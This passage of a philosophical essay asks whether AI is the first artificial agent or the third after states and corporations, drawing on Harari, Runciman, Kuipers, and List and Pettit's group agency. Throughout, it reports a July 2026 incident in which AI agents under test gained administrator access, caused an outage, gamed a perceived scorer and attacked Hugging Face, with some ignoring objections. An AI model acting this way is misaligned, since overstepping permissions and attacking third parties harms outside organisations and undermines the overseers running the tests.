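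At Davos, Harari compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom, according to legend, King Vortigern brought to Britain to fight his wars, and who then took the country for themselves. The mercenaries had different goals from their employer. The agents in July wanted the pass mark that OpenAI had set them, and went to absurd and illegal lengths to get it. An employer should worry about that too, but it is a different problem from disloyalty.

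### What talk of AI agency hides

The linguist Emily Bender would object to a sentence such as "700 agents attacked Hugging Face". In March 2023, Harari and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper comparing language models to parrots, published a reply. They argued that this kind of language credits machines with agency they don't have, and that accountability belongs to the people who build them.

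The July incidents provide many examples for her argument. According to METR's timeline, agents had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the affected system, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving each other messages again, and by the 11th the attack on Hugging Face was fully under way. Describing this only as rogue agents attacking a company leaves out that people had stopped the tests and then chosen to restart them. AISI, the British institute, acknowledges that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

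Bender is right that the companies and institutes are responsible and that careless wording lets them avoid blame. But their responsibility doesn't show that the agents decided nothing. A man who leaves his gate open is responsible if his dog bites the postman, even though the dog did the biting.

Leaving the agents out also makes the events very hard to explain. The agents believed a scorer was reading their work, so they held back answers that would have passed. OpenAI had not installed such a scorer, so the engineers running the test had no reason to believe this, and the mistake was the agents' own. To explain the attack, we have to mention both the agents' false belief about the test and the goal they were pursuing, and that combination is roughly what philosophers mean by functional agency.

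Bender could answer that there was no picture, only text that resembled the reasoning of people who have one. That may be true of what goes on inside a model. But the text guided what the agents did for several days, and a description that mentions only OpenAI and its engineers doesn't explain why the agents targeted Hugging Face.

### Markets, bureaucracies and models

Another objection comes from the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. In a March 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use information other people have accumulated. In their view, people who debate whether the models are intelligent agents have chosen the wrong category. The price of wheat summarizes what thousands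 of buyers and sellers know about the harvest, though none of them knows all of it. A bureaucracy summarizes people by sorting them into the categories on a form, and a language model does something similar with an enormous amount of human writing.

This account is persuasive for a chatbot that answers questions, but less so for systems that act over many steps. The article is mainly about models, whereas an agent is a model joined to software that carries out its suggestions, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, perhaps thousands of times. The model could be a summary of human writing even though the whole system acts.

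Gopnik has also argued that language models pass on what people already know, while children find out how the world works by trying things. The agents in July did try things when their workspaces kept restarting for no obvious reason. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but METR describes how they gave up that theory as more agents reported restarts with plenty of free memory. One agent then made a far too confident prediction about the next wave of restarts, which others quickly showed was wrong. Eventually, one built an automatic monitor to help decide between the remaining explanations. The agents were not especially good scientists, but they could not have found the answer in anything people had written, because the question was about the particular machines they were running on that week.

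Farrell and his co-authors could reply that the agents had learned how to investigate a fault from human writing. Most engineers have too, and that does not make them a cultural technology. The social-technology view may still be right about what models are made from, but it does not follow that a system built on a model can't be an agent.

Grouping AI with bureaucracies makes better sense of the message board than Harari's talk of aliens does. Within days, the agents had coordinators, an owner for each piece of work, handover files and a procedure for vetoes, much of which would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large office. Farrell and his co-authors could take that as support for their grouping. But they treat AI and bureaucracies as technologies, while Runciman, who also groups them together, thinks they are agents.

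## Runciman's claim that states and corporations were artificial agents before AI

Runciman compared organisations with thinking machines well before ChatGPT appeared. He gave a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* at a large machine-learning conference in 2017 and published *The Handover* in 2023.

Runciman begins the book by describing AI in familiar terms, as a set of superhuman machines that we build for our own convenience and could lose control of. He then says that we have lived this story before, and describes some older superhuman devices in almost the same words. He doesn't reveal until the fourth page that he means states and corporations.

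The trick works partly because the description is so loose, and one could write much the same about cities or money. The argument behind it is more specific. It goes roughly like this:

1. A group of people can do things and reach conclusions that nobody could explain by looking at its members one at a time.
2. Since the seventeenth century, people have turned this ability into a kind of mechanism, which runs whoever fills the posts, outlives them, and works in very different countries.
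3. Anything that people have made and that acts in the world in its own right is an artificial agent, whether or not it can think.
4. Modern states and corporations are therefore artificial agents, and they are much older than AI.
5. They have already transformed human life once, and they are now building AI and competing to control it, so their history is the best guide we have to living with it.

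Critics have attacked nearly all of this. The dispute with Harari depends mostly on whether a group does anything beyond what its members do, and on how little Runciman requires for something to count as an agent.

### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman gets his picture of the state from Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which came out shortly after the English Civil War. Hobbes asks why, if life is only a movement of limbs that starts from some part inside, we shouldn't say that a machine with springs and wheels, such as a watch, has an artificial life. In his account, the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. He says people can go further and imitate nature's best work by making an artificial man, the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and is meant to protect them. Kearns's *Reading Hobbes in the pandemic* quotes Hobbes as calling sovereignty the state's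 "Artificiall Soul". The engraving at the front of *Leviathan* shows a giant whose body is made up of many little people.

Runciman doesn't take the picture of the state as a robot too literally, since nobody can touch a state as one can touch a robot, so he tries out other descriptions. The state might be an algorithm, like a recipe, which we can't eat although we can eat the result. Or it may be something like an artificial brain, as the historian of science George Dyson suggested. Runciman likes the idea of calling the state an AI but thinks it doesn't fit, because Hobbes never credits the state with intelligence. Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He preferred monarchy, though he knew that a king could be an idiot, because the machine had to work whether clever people or fools were running it.

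That leaves the state as an artificial agent, which exists to act. Runciman explains the difference between thinking and acting with a management training exercise in which a team has to cross a carpet that stands for a river full of sharks, stepping only on a few sheets of paper. The gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone, so the members have to form a sort of bridge and agree on a plan. He calls the first a collective body and the second a collective mind, and a group can have either without the other. His example of a body without a mind is the slaves who built the pyramids, who supplied the strength but had no say. (Most Egyptologists now think that the builders were not slaves, but this doesn't affect his point.) A team of architects can be a mind without a body, because it can agree on a design without lifting anything.

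Runciman says that the state surpasses us in the consequences of its actions, not in thought. This makes his claim easier to defend but less interesting. He describes the state's decision-making as "recognisably human", so perhaps people make the decisions and the state only magnifies their effects, as a crane magnifies its driver's strength. Harari would call a crane a tool. To show that a state is more than a tool, Runciman has to show that nobody in particular controls it.

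### Who is driving

The power of states does little to support Runciman's claim that they are agents. Donohoe (2023), who was Ireland's minister for public expenditure at the time, gives some good examples of that power in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*. A social insurance system can affect people's health for a century, and a government that decides to educate children can change the direction of a society. No individual could do either. But a crane can also do something no individual could, such as lift a steel girder, and that doesn't make it an agent.

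The long life of organisations gives him a better argument. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's notice for the event *Handing Over Control with David Runciman* describes states and corporations as entities that "need never die". The book makes the more cautious claim that they all die eventually but can easily outlast everyone who works for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, explains that a corporation remains the same entity even after every part of it has changed, like the ship of Theseus. Courts can also hold it responsible for wrongdoing when nobody knows which employee was at fault.

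In 2015 the British Treasury finished repaying money it had borrowed to fight the First World War. The ministers who borrowed it were all dead by then, and the ministers who repaid it had not made the original promise. The promise was Britain's, and it is hard to see who else it could have belonged to. In this respect a state differs from a tool such as a crane, which has no commitments of its own that could outlast its operator.

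Runciman's argument also relies on states and corporations continuing to work regardless of who runs them. In the Lewis and Runciman conversation, he praised the American state as an impersonal machine that carries on while presidents come and go, and said that Donald Trump was dangerous because he was making it personal. He also said that technology companies usually replace their rule-breaking founders with boring managers, though he was not sure that Elon Musk's companies would do the same.

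These examples partly weaken his argument. If a president or a founder can turn a state or company into a personal possession, then how far it runs by itself depends on who is in charge. He therefore has to claim that most well-established states and companies are hard to capture in this way, which is a matter of degree.

Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, goes further and denies that the state was ever as independent as Runciman claims. In his view, it served a particular class by forcing open markets and securing cheap labour, and the autonomous state is Runciman's wish rather than a historical fact. Eagleton may well be right about the British Empire, but a state can serve a class and still act, as lawyers and estate agents do when they serve clients. His argument weakens the idea that the state is impersonal more than the idea that it is an agent.

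### The First Singularity

Runciman calls the changes that came as these organisations spread the First Singularity. Economic growth had been almost flat for thousands of years, then surged within two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, huge cities grew in unpromising places, and schooling and leisure were no longer limited to a few. He thinks this changed human life as much as futurists expect AI to.

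Runciman is careful to claim only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" the change, and he mentions other explanations, including the Industrial Revolution, capitalism and luck. His claim is very hard to deny, but the same is true of coal and clean water. The name "First Singularity" suggests that a new type of agent transformed humanity, but his evidence is mainly that a new type of organisation spread at about the same time. Donohoe takes the term to mean the power that science gave people over nature, which leaves out states and corporations.

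Runciman is more convincing when he says that states and corporations were the "begetters" of AI as well as its forerunners, since they paid for the computers and employed the engineers. But he sometimes takes the comparison too far. In a review for Air Mail, Ross Anderson quotes his passage on the research that led to the internet, in which the American state pays for machines to talk to machines because "it could see the value, being a machine itself". The Pentagon officials who approved the money had ordinary reasons to do with computing and the Cold War, and calling the state a machine doesn't help explain their decision.

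Critics also object to Runciman's claim that "we" built states and corporations for our own convenience, to lead safer, healthier and happier lives. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, and calls the process less a handover than a "smash-and-grab". In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Steve Donoghue objects that power shapes states and profit shapes corporations, and that neither ever began as a tool.

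Donoghue's claim is too strong, since people have founded plenty of hospitals and water companies to keep others healthy. But if he is broadly right, the doubt is about whether states and corporations are artificial, not whether they are agents, because something that grew out of conquest and bargaining without anyone designing it is more like a language than a robot.

### Why three?

Runciman admits that modern states have some connection with ancient Rome, just as today's deep-learning systems do with the mainframe computers of the last century. But he leaves Rome and the Catholic Church out of his count because they were much harder to copy.

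This is doubtful as history. Eagleton points out that feudalism also spread over vast areas. The Romans also did a good deal of copying. Archaeologists have found bronze tablets from several towns in Roman Spain with almost the same town constitution, apart from the town's name. The Catholic Church similarly founded monasteries all over Europe on the written rule of St Benedict. Runciman could fairly reply that these were copies of towns and monasteries, not of Rome or the Church as a whole, whereas the world now has nearly two hundred states.

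Even if he is right about that, it isn't clear why being easy to copy should matter to agency. Chairs are easy to copy but aren't agents, and if a laboratory built a single AI agent and then lost the plans, nobody would conclude that it had stopped being an agent. Replicability may explain how states and corporations came to dominate the world, and it does make them more like manufactured goods. That makes Denmark a better first comparison for AI than the papacy, but it is no reason to deny that the papacy is an agent.

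The Church is one of several awkward cases. Anderson asks whether a political party, a labour union or a bowling team is a machine in Runciman's sense, and complains that Runciman leaves readers to guess. A Merion West review makes a similar complaint about the words "robot" and "state", as does Eagleton about "artificial". These reviewers have little else in common, so the book's definitions probably are unclear.

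Markets raise a different difficulty, because Runciman has sometimes grouped them with corporations. The speaker's biography for his 2017 talk describes him as interested in how robots differ from "artificial corporations and markets". Smith's favourable review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, calls the market another inhuman decision-maker, which states have largely served in recent decades. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), also favourable, quotes Runciman's remark that efficient markets would be the closest thing to an oracle in a secular world.

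The best reason for not counting markets as artificial agents may be that a market, like an oracle, gives answers but doesn't act on them. In Runciman's terms, it comes close to thought without action. A wheat market produces a price, but it owns no wheat, employs nobody and can't sign a contract. It also holds no meetings where someone could propose a different aim.

Yet markets have enormous effects. A run on a currency can bring down a government, and if an agent needs only the ability to act in the world, it is hard to see why the market should not count as one. Runciman needs a stricter definition to exclude markets, but one that requires stable aims, for example, might also exclude shell companies and some of the weaker states.

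Harari says that AI is the first artificial agent, so a single earlier one is enough to make him wrong, whether it was the East India Company or the diocese of Rome. Critics who want to add churches and unions to Runciman's list are giving him more examples to use against Harari.

### The textbook definition

Kuipers, a computer scientist, compared corporations with AI eleven years before Runciman, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small. He argued that people already shared the planet with artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents, namely corporations, and had failed to notice.

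He takes his definition from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading textbook, which defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as a robot's motors. The bank that refused the woman her van easily fits this definition, because it perceives her through an application form and acts on her through a letter.

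The trouble is that a thermostat fits too, so a bank that passes this test has shown very little.

Kuipers asks for more than this. He says a corporation can have goals, make plans to achieve them and use its resources to carry out those plans, which brings it close to functional agency. In his account, some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of the people who work there. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. In other cases, one person reaches a decision and suitable colleagues check it against the company's goals and values before anyone acts.

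Someone who believes that only people decide could object that much of this consists of people thinking. Kuipers replies that Apple got rid of Steve Jobs in 1985, which he argues would have been impossible if the company and its founder had been the same agent. Strictly speaking, the board took away Jobs's duties and he resigned a few months later. Kuipers accepts that the episode can also be described as office politics among senior managers. He thinks both descriptions are true, in the way that a person's choice is also a contest between groups of neurons that one group wins.

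The Jobs case proves that a company is not the same agent as its founder, but not that Apple was anything more than the directors and managers who wanted him out. Runciman's example of OpenAI's dismissal of Altman has the same weakness. The argument needs a case in which an organisation does something that none of the people in charge of it wanted.

Kuipers makes more modest claims than Runciman in some ways. He says that a tiny corporation's agency is effectively indistinguishable from that of the people who created it, so a plumber who incorporates himself has not created a new agent. He also thinks that corporations lack consciousness, and therefore can't feel shame or guilt, and that they lack imagination, so Apple had to rely on Jobs for it. In 2012 he thought computers were equally far behind people in imagination. By the time Runciman wrote his introduction, he could include software-generated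 pictures of avocado-shaped chairs, which he said already looked quaint.

Kuipers makes a stronger claim about companies' drive to survive, though, than the evidence so far supports for AI. Companies that fail to protect their wealth are driven out by competition, so those still in business tend to behave as if they wanted to survive. He says a robot may or may not have such a drive, depending on its design. The agents that gave up their own runs in July 2026 to help the others pass did not protect themselves as surviving companies tend to do.

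He also groups companies with unions, governments large and small, and "churches old and new", because all of them can own property, sign contracts and face prosecution. By that count, the United States, Apple and the Catholic Church all belong to one kind of artificial agent, and AI would be the second kind rather than the third.

### A plant that no director wants

The main objection to both Kuipers and Runciman is that organisations are only people. Donohoe writes that states and corporations have no life of their own and don't exist independently of voters or shareholders. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on legal personality, makes the objection in legal terms, arguing that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders.

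Lawyers have long argued about this. *From Slaves to Synths* contrasts a fiction theory, on which the corporation exists only because the law creates it, with a realist theory, on which it acts through people but develops its own interests and identity. Harari's remark about make-believe fits the fiction theory, but Runciman is harder to place. According to Engelsberg Ideas, he regards the state as a mechanical fiction that we believe in because it works as efficiently as a machine. Harari, by contrast, thinks a corporation works because we believe in it.

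A company's decision need not be the decision of any person in it, even though no company could exist without people.

Suppose a chemical company has three directors, Anna, Ben and Clara, and a rule that it will build a new plant only if the plant is safe, lawful and profitable. Anna thinks the plant would be lawful and profitable but not safe. Ben doubts only that it would be lawful, and Clara doubts only that it would be profitable.

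| | Safe? | Lawful? | Profitable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the chair asks whether to build, all three directors vote no. But if the board votes on each of the three conditions separately and then applies the rule, each condition passes two to one, and the company builds a plant that every director opposes.

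The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). They point out that the board can't simply adopt the majority view on every question. If it did, it would hold that the plant is safe, lawful and profitable, that it should build any plant that is all three, and that it should not build this one. Requiring unanimity would remove the contradiction, but the board would then have no view on whether the plant is safe.

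In 2002 they had proved that the problem is general. When questions depend on one another in this way, no voting rule can accept any set of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, treat every question alike, and still guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent with each other. A group that wants consistent answers therefore sometimes has to overrule its own majority.

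List and Pettit conclude that such a group has to form judgements of its own. They see nothing mysterious in this, because the directors' opinions on all the questions, together with the procedure, completely determine what the board decides. But knowing only what the directors think about building isn't enough to work out whether the board will build. A supplier who wants to predict what the company will do should look at its commitments rather than ask the directors how they feel about the plant.

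The example is more realistic if the votes are months apart. The board might settle the safety question in January and tell the regulator, settle the legal question in March, and consider profits in June. By then, refusing to build would mean going back on what it had already told others. This is roughly how organisations often end up with policies that nobody likes.

Someone who thinks that only people decide can reply that people did all of this. They wrote the rule, chose to vote on each condition separately and cast all nine votes. They could also have prevented the result. Anna could have voted against the plant's lawfulness as well as its safety, and the proposal would have failed on lawfulness by two votes to one. Or the three of them could have talked, discovered that they all opposed the plant, and dropped the proposal.

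The reply is correct about where the votes came from, and it shows that the directors could have stopped the board. But it doesn't identify a person who decided to build. When the neighbours complain, Anna, Ben and Clara can each truthfully say they were against it. Saying that the three of them decided together is very close to saying that the board decided. This is a problem for Harari, because people supplied everything that went into the decision, yet none of them had reached that decision themselves.

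Still, the example proves less than Runciman needs, because it depends on an unusual pattern of doubts. Suppose each director doubts exactly one condition, chosen at random. The doubts fall on three different conditions in only 6 of the 27 possible arrangements, or about 22 per cent. In the others, at least two directors doubt the same condition, so that condition fails and the board rejects the plant, as its members wanted. On most questions, a board probably decides what most of its members think.

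A gap between the members' opinions and the result can't be enough to make a group an agent, because a spreadsheet containing the same nine votes would produce the same answer, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent. For List and Pettit, agency also depends on how an organisation behaves over time, for instance whether it keeps to its aims and acts on what it has accepted. A company that builds the plant, hires staff for it and defends it in court for twenty years has shown much more of this than three people who vote once and go home.

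### The people in the machine

Runciman concedes that states and corporations are still partly human in make-up, and he says outright that they are not purely mechanical. He compares the state with Frankenstein's monster, except that the state's human parts are still alive and join in willingly.

Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, considers this the central flaw in the comparison, because AI can increasingly exist apart from the people who created it and states and corporations can't. The objection does little to weaken the claim that organisations are agents, since the board consisted entirely of people and still reached a decision that none of them shared. It matters more when Runciman moves from organisations to AI, because the people in a company can understand what it is doing and sometimes refuse to help, whereas the bank's loan model has no parts that could refuse.

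Runciman does not expect the human element in states and corporations to last for ever. He suggests that thinking machines may finally let them escape it, and asks who will rescue us if the power of the state joins with the power of the computer in ways we can't control. Anna, Ben and Clara could still have gone to lunch and called off the plant. But if software cast the nine votes, the company would have the same rule and the same plant, with no person in the boardroom for Harari and Runciman to disagree about.

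## Four meanings of agent and which of them make AI the first

A chemical company that builds a plant no director wants is an agent by some standards but not others, and so is a group of AI agents attacking a website. Harari and Runciman use four such standards between them, usually without saying which one they mean.

### The four standards

*Causal participation* means changing what happens in a network. The French sociologist Bruno Latour defended this very loose standard in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), where anything that makes a difference to what someone else does counts as an actor. Elsewhere he gives the example of a speed bump, which slows drivers down much as a policeman would. Latour had a point, because a history of the bank that left out its forms and files wouldn't explain much. But philosophers usually expect more of an agent. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* sets out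 the standard view that an event is an action only if somebody brings it about intentionally. A speed bump has no intentions, so on this view it doesn't act.

*Functional agency*, List and Pettit's standard, requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses himself as an example. He believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The beliefs and goals don't have to feel like anything. A belief is whatever tracks the world and guides action, so a company's sales forecast or a pattern of numbers inside an AI model might qualify.

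The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a variant in which something has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them lets us predict much of what it does. This works for a chess opponent but not for a volcano, whose behaviour physics predicts better. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that Dennett has mistaken evidence for a definition. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself. List treats successful prediction the same way, as evidence that something really has beliefs and goals.

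Harari's standard for an agent is *unmediated decision*, a choice among options with no human judgement between the input and the act, though he never states it in those words. In 2023, Fortune reported him telling an audience in London that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He was then still calling AI the first *tool* that decides by itself. In his later essay for Barnes & Noble, he writes that AI isn't a tool.

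A person may still start the process. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that robots that wait for instructions act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List replies that such a system is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. His reply is convincing for long tasks, because someone who sets an AI agent to work in the morning and reads the results in the evening has not judged what it did in between.

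*Accountable agency* is the capacity to be bound by a decision, answer for it and bear its consequences. The publicity for Runciman's book describes states and corporations as machines that can make choices and "sustain the consequences of what has been chosen". This is advertising copy, but it fits his interest in institutions that outlive the people who run them.

Legal personhood is not enough for accountable agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit money, but can't sign a contract.

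### Nine cases

The table applies these standards to nine things. "Probably" and "probably not" mark disputed answers.

| | Causal participation | Functional agency | Unmediated decision | Accountable agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Land mine | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Carrier pigeon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
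| Office rule book | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Company | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| State | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Feed-ranking system | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| AI agent | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

If causal participation is enough to make something an agent, then everything is an agent, including the clay tablets of Mesopotamia. This definition is therefore useless for deciding which nonhuman agent came first.

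No person makes a judgment between a drop in temperature and the heating coming on, or between a farmer's step and a mine exploding. Thermostats and mines are still doubtful cases of unmediated decision because it isn't clear that either of them chooses. Both do if choosing only means producing different results for different inputs. A mine doesn't if choosing means comparing options against a goal, but that stricter definition already includes part of functional agency. The table uses the looser definition to keep unmediated decision separate from functional agency.

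The rule book is doubtful for another reason. The bank's clerk exercises almost no judgement, so one could say that the rule refuses the loan by itself. But he might notice an extra zero typed on the form, and that small amount of judgement could matter to the applicant.

Companies and states probably fail the test of unmediated decision because people make judgements throughout. The chemical company's decision to build the plant was mediated too, even though no individual made it. No director judged that the company should build the plant, but the directors' judgements still came between the proposal and the building work.

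Under accountable agency, the answer for companies is based on what they can do, and their record is much worse. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank off the Belgian coast, killing almost two hundred people, and an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Nobody was held legally responsible to a fitting extent, and List uses the case to show how responsibility can go missing. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because the law then required them to prove the guilt of a sufficiently senior individual.

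A company can pay compensation, lose its licence and keep a promise after everyone who made the promise has left, and the definition of accountable agency requires no more than that. States can do the same, although it is often hard to make them. Kuipers denies that corporations can feel guilt or take responsibility as a person does, and would rather call them "legal agents" than legal persons, but the definition doesn't require guilt or that kind of responsibility.

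### Whether companies really have aims

The most important dispute in the table is whether a company has functional agency. List argues that it does, starting from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit, and scholars of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without assuming it has aims, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, which is much the same reason physicists have for believing in electromagnetic fields.

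List doesn't extend this to every group. The pedestrians in a street are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike act together, but he holds that the agents are still the individual workers.

The argument is weaker than the comparison with physics suggests. Biologists often write that genes "want" to be copied because this is a useful way to think about evolution, but they don't conclude that genes have desires. List could answer that biologists know how to restate this in terms of which genes spread. The argument then depends on whether we can restate talk about companies in the same way.

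*Groups as fictional agents* describes the view that a group is a useful fiction whose supposed beliefs and desires merely reflect those of its members. Pettit accepts this for some cases, such as the bond market and the electorate. When a newspaper reports that the bond market is nervous, it means that many traders are. But it is hard to translate "the company has decided to build" into the wishes of directors who all opposed building. This is why the answer for companies and states is "probably".

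Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business ethics, makes a more radical objection. As Fourie summarises it, only individuals literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds for intentions to exist in. Organisations have only "as if" intentions. This would support Harari's claim that corporate decisions are make-believe, but he can't use the argument because it also rules out intentions in an AI without consciousness. Such an AI would be neither the first artificial agent nor the third. Harari has already said that a machine can decide without feeling anything.

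### Companies as AI built from people

List also claims that companies and AI systems are agents of the same general kind. If something counts as a belief because of the role it plays, it doesn't matter what it is made of. He names three sorts of "hardware" that can support an agent: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in organisations. He writes that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people. Companies and AI systems both have to combine information from different sources, revise their beliefs when the facts change, and keep those beliefs reasonably consistent.

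List therefore doesn't share Runciman's hesitation about calling the state an AI. If we put List's three sorts of hardware in order of appearance, AI comes third, as it does for Runciman, but they count differently. List includes living things and groups companies with states, whereas Runciman leaves out living things and counts companies and states separately.

The parallel between companies and AI systems breaks down over the role of people, as List acknowledges in a footnote. People *make up* a company, but they only *cause* an AI system to exist. The directors' opinions and the voting procedure settle what the chemical company's board decides, so List and Pettit had to prove that a group's view can't always be the majority's view on each question. An engineer's opinions don't settle what her AI system will do next, just as a mother's opinions don't settle what her adult son will do. No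 similar proof exists for AI, and List thinks none is needed.

List, a philosopher who also thinks that companies are agents, infers that AI systems can become even more autonomous than organisations, since they may need little or no human input once running. This is very close to what Harari thinks is new about AI.

### Is the definition too generous?

An obvious objection to functional agency is that almost anything qualifies. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems immediately meet List and Pettit's definition, and that their own standard example is a simple robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. *Instrumental Robots* also says the conditions are easy to satisfy, and applies them to AlphaGo Zero, which represents the position on a Go board and works towards winning.

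Read literally, the conditions also fit a thermostat. It has a part that tracks the temperature, a setting, and a switch that acts on the difference. The Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built an oven that regulated its own temperature in about 1620, three decades before Hobbes published *Leviathan*. If Drebbel's oven was an agent, then Harari is wrong that AI is the first artificial agent, and Runciman is wrong that modern states and corporations were the first two.

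List answers the objection with the example of a chess computer. We could describe the computer as considering its options and choosing the best one. But we could explain its behaviour just as well without mentioning choice, by describing it as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next. List proposes that we treat something as an agent that makes choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. It usually does for people, but not for the thermostat or the chess computer.

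This reply deals with Drebbel's oven, but it creates a problem for Harari. Facebook's feed-ranking software estimated how likely each post was to hold a user's attention and put the most promising ones at the top. Saying that the software "wanted" engagement adds almost nothing to this explanation. The software is far more complicated than a thermostat, but one sentence still covers most of what it did in Myanmar. By List's test, it probably lacked functional agency, even though it made choices with no person in between.

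The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are different because their false belief about a scorer helps explain what they did. List proposes testing whether such a belief controls an action by removing the belief to see whether the action stops, then restoring it in similar circumstances to see whether the action returns. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for the July agents, but their messages constantly referred to the scorer.

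People sometimes object that software can't choose, because its code and input fix what it will do. List replies that this confuses two levels of description. If we describe every microchip, or every neuron, perhaps only one next step is possible. A description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail and is compatible with several next steps. A sceptic could call this a gap in our description rather than a real option for the machine. But if brains are deterministic, the same objection applies to them, so it doesn't support the claim that people can choose and software can't.

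The linguists and computer scientists who compared language models to parrots would doubt that AI agents have stable beliefs, since a model may give different users different answers. List accepts that this is largely a question for experiments. He cites research that found language models develop internal representations of space and time, which stay much the same however a question is worded.

Enactivist philosophers use a stricter definition, on which an agent must maintain itself as a distinct thing and its standards of success must come from what it needs to go on existing. Fourie reports that two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current large language models are not agents. A company arguably comes closer, because it ceases to exist if it can't pay its debts, whereas nothing comparable happens to a model that fails a test. Enactivists would probably reject companies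 too, because they ground agency in living bodies. If they are right about AI, it is neither the first nonhuman agent nor the third.

Another response to the worry about generosity is to measure agency by degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, drops the requirement that an AI agent have mental states like a person's. In later work, which Fourie describes, they profile systems by how autonomous they are, how much they can affect, how complex their goals are and how many kinds of task they can do. A thermostat then scores close to zero on every count. This is probably the best approach for regulators, but it can't settle which agent came first, because somebody still has to decide how much agency is enough.

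### What Harari needs

Unmediated decision alone doesn't make AI the first nonhuman agent, because thermostats and land mines met that standard earlier. Functional agency alone doesn't support Harari's claim either, since companies and states probably have it.

Combining the two gives a much better result. It excludes the thermostat and the mine because they have no significant aims, and companies and states because they rely on people's judgements throughout. Only the pigeon and the AI agent are left. Harari can exclude the pigeon because his claim is about things people have made. Pigeon fanciers did breed homing pigeons over many generations, selecting for results without understanding the brain that produced them, much like training a model. But they started with a bird that could already find food and avoid hawks, whereas AI developers start with random numbers.

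A bank that let a computer refuse loans by a fixed formula raises another difficulty. It had aims, and nobody in it judged individual cases, so the bank as a whole seems to have met both standards decades before anybody built an AI agent. To avoid this conclusion, Harari has to require that the same thing has the aims and makes the choice. The old bank would not meet that requirement, because its aims came from the managers' policy and its refusals came from a formula that was not trying to achieve anything. The requirement is reasonable, but Harari doesn't mention it.

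His claim, then, is that AI agents are the first things people have made that both pursue a goal and choose how to pursue it, with no human judgement in between. This is probably true, but it excludes the software in his main historical example and places the change later than he does. Facebook's ranking system in 2016 was powerful and acted without anyone checking each choice, but it was closer to the old bank's formula than to the agents of 2026.

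### What Runciman needs

Runciman asks only that an agent have the "ability to act in the world". If that means only causal participation, the printing press is an agent too, and AI is nowhere near third. To count AI as third, he therefore needs functional agency. Companies, states and AI agents probably have it, so AI comes third if one counts organisations as he does.

The case for including AI on his list is also stronger now than when he made it. The systems in his introduction could draw pictures and pass law exams, but it was a stretch to say that they acted. A system that spends days dividing up work, testing theories and breaking into computers is a much better example of an artificial agent.

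The count changes if an agent must be accountable. Companies and states meet this standard. Britain, for example, repaid its war debt. Whether an AI agent meets it depends on which part of accountability is meant.

List gives three conditions for holding something responsible: it must be able to judge what is right or wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it does. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons. Pettit calls such bodies "conversable". In 2021, List wrote that he was not claiming that any truly conversable AI existed.

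AI agents have come closer since then. Some of the July agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, and a few refused to take part. This at least resembles making a moral judgement and acting on it. But other agents noted the objection and carried on, which weakens the case that AI agents act on moral judgements.

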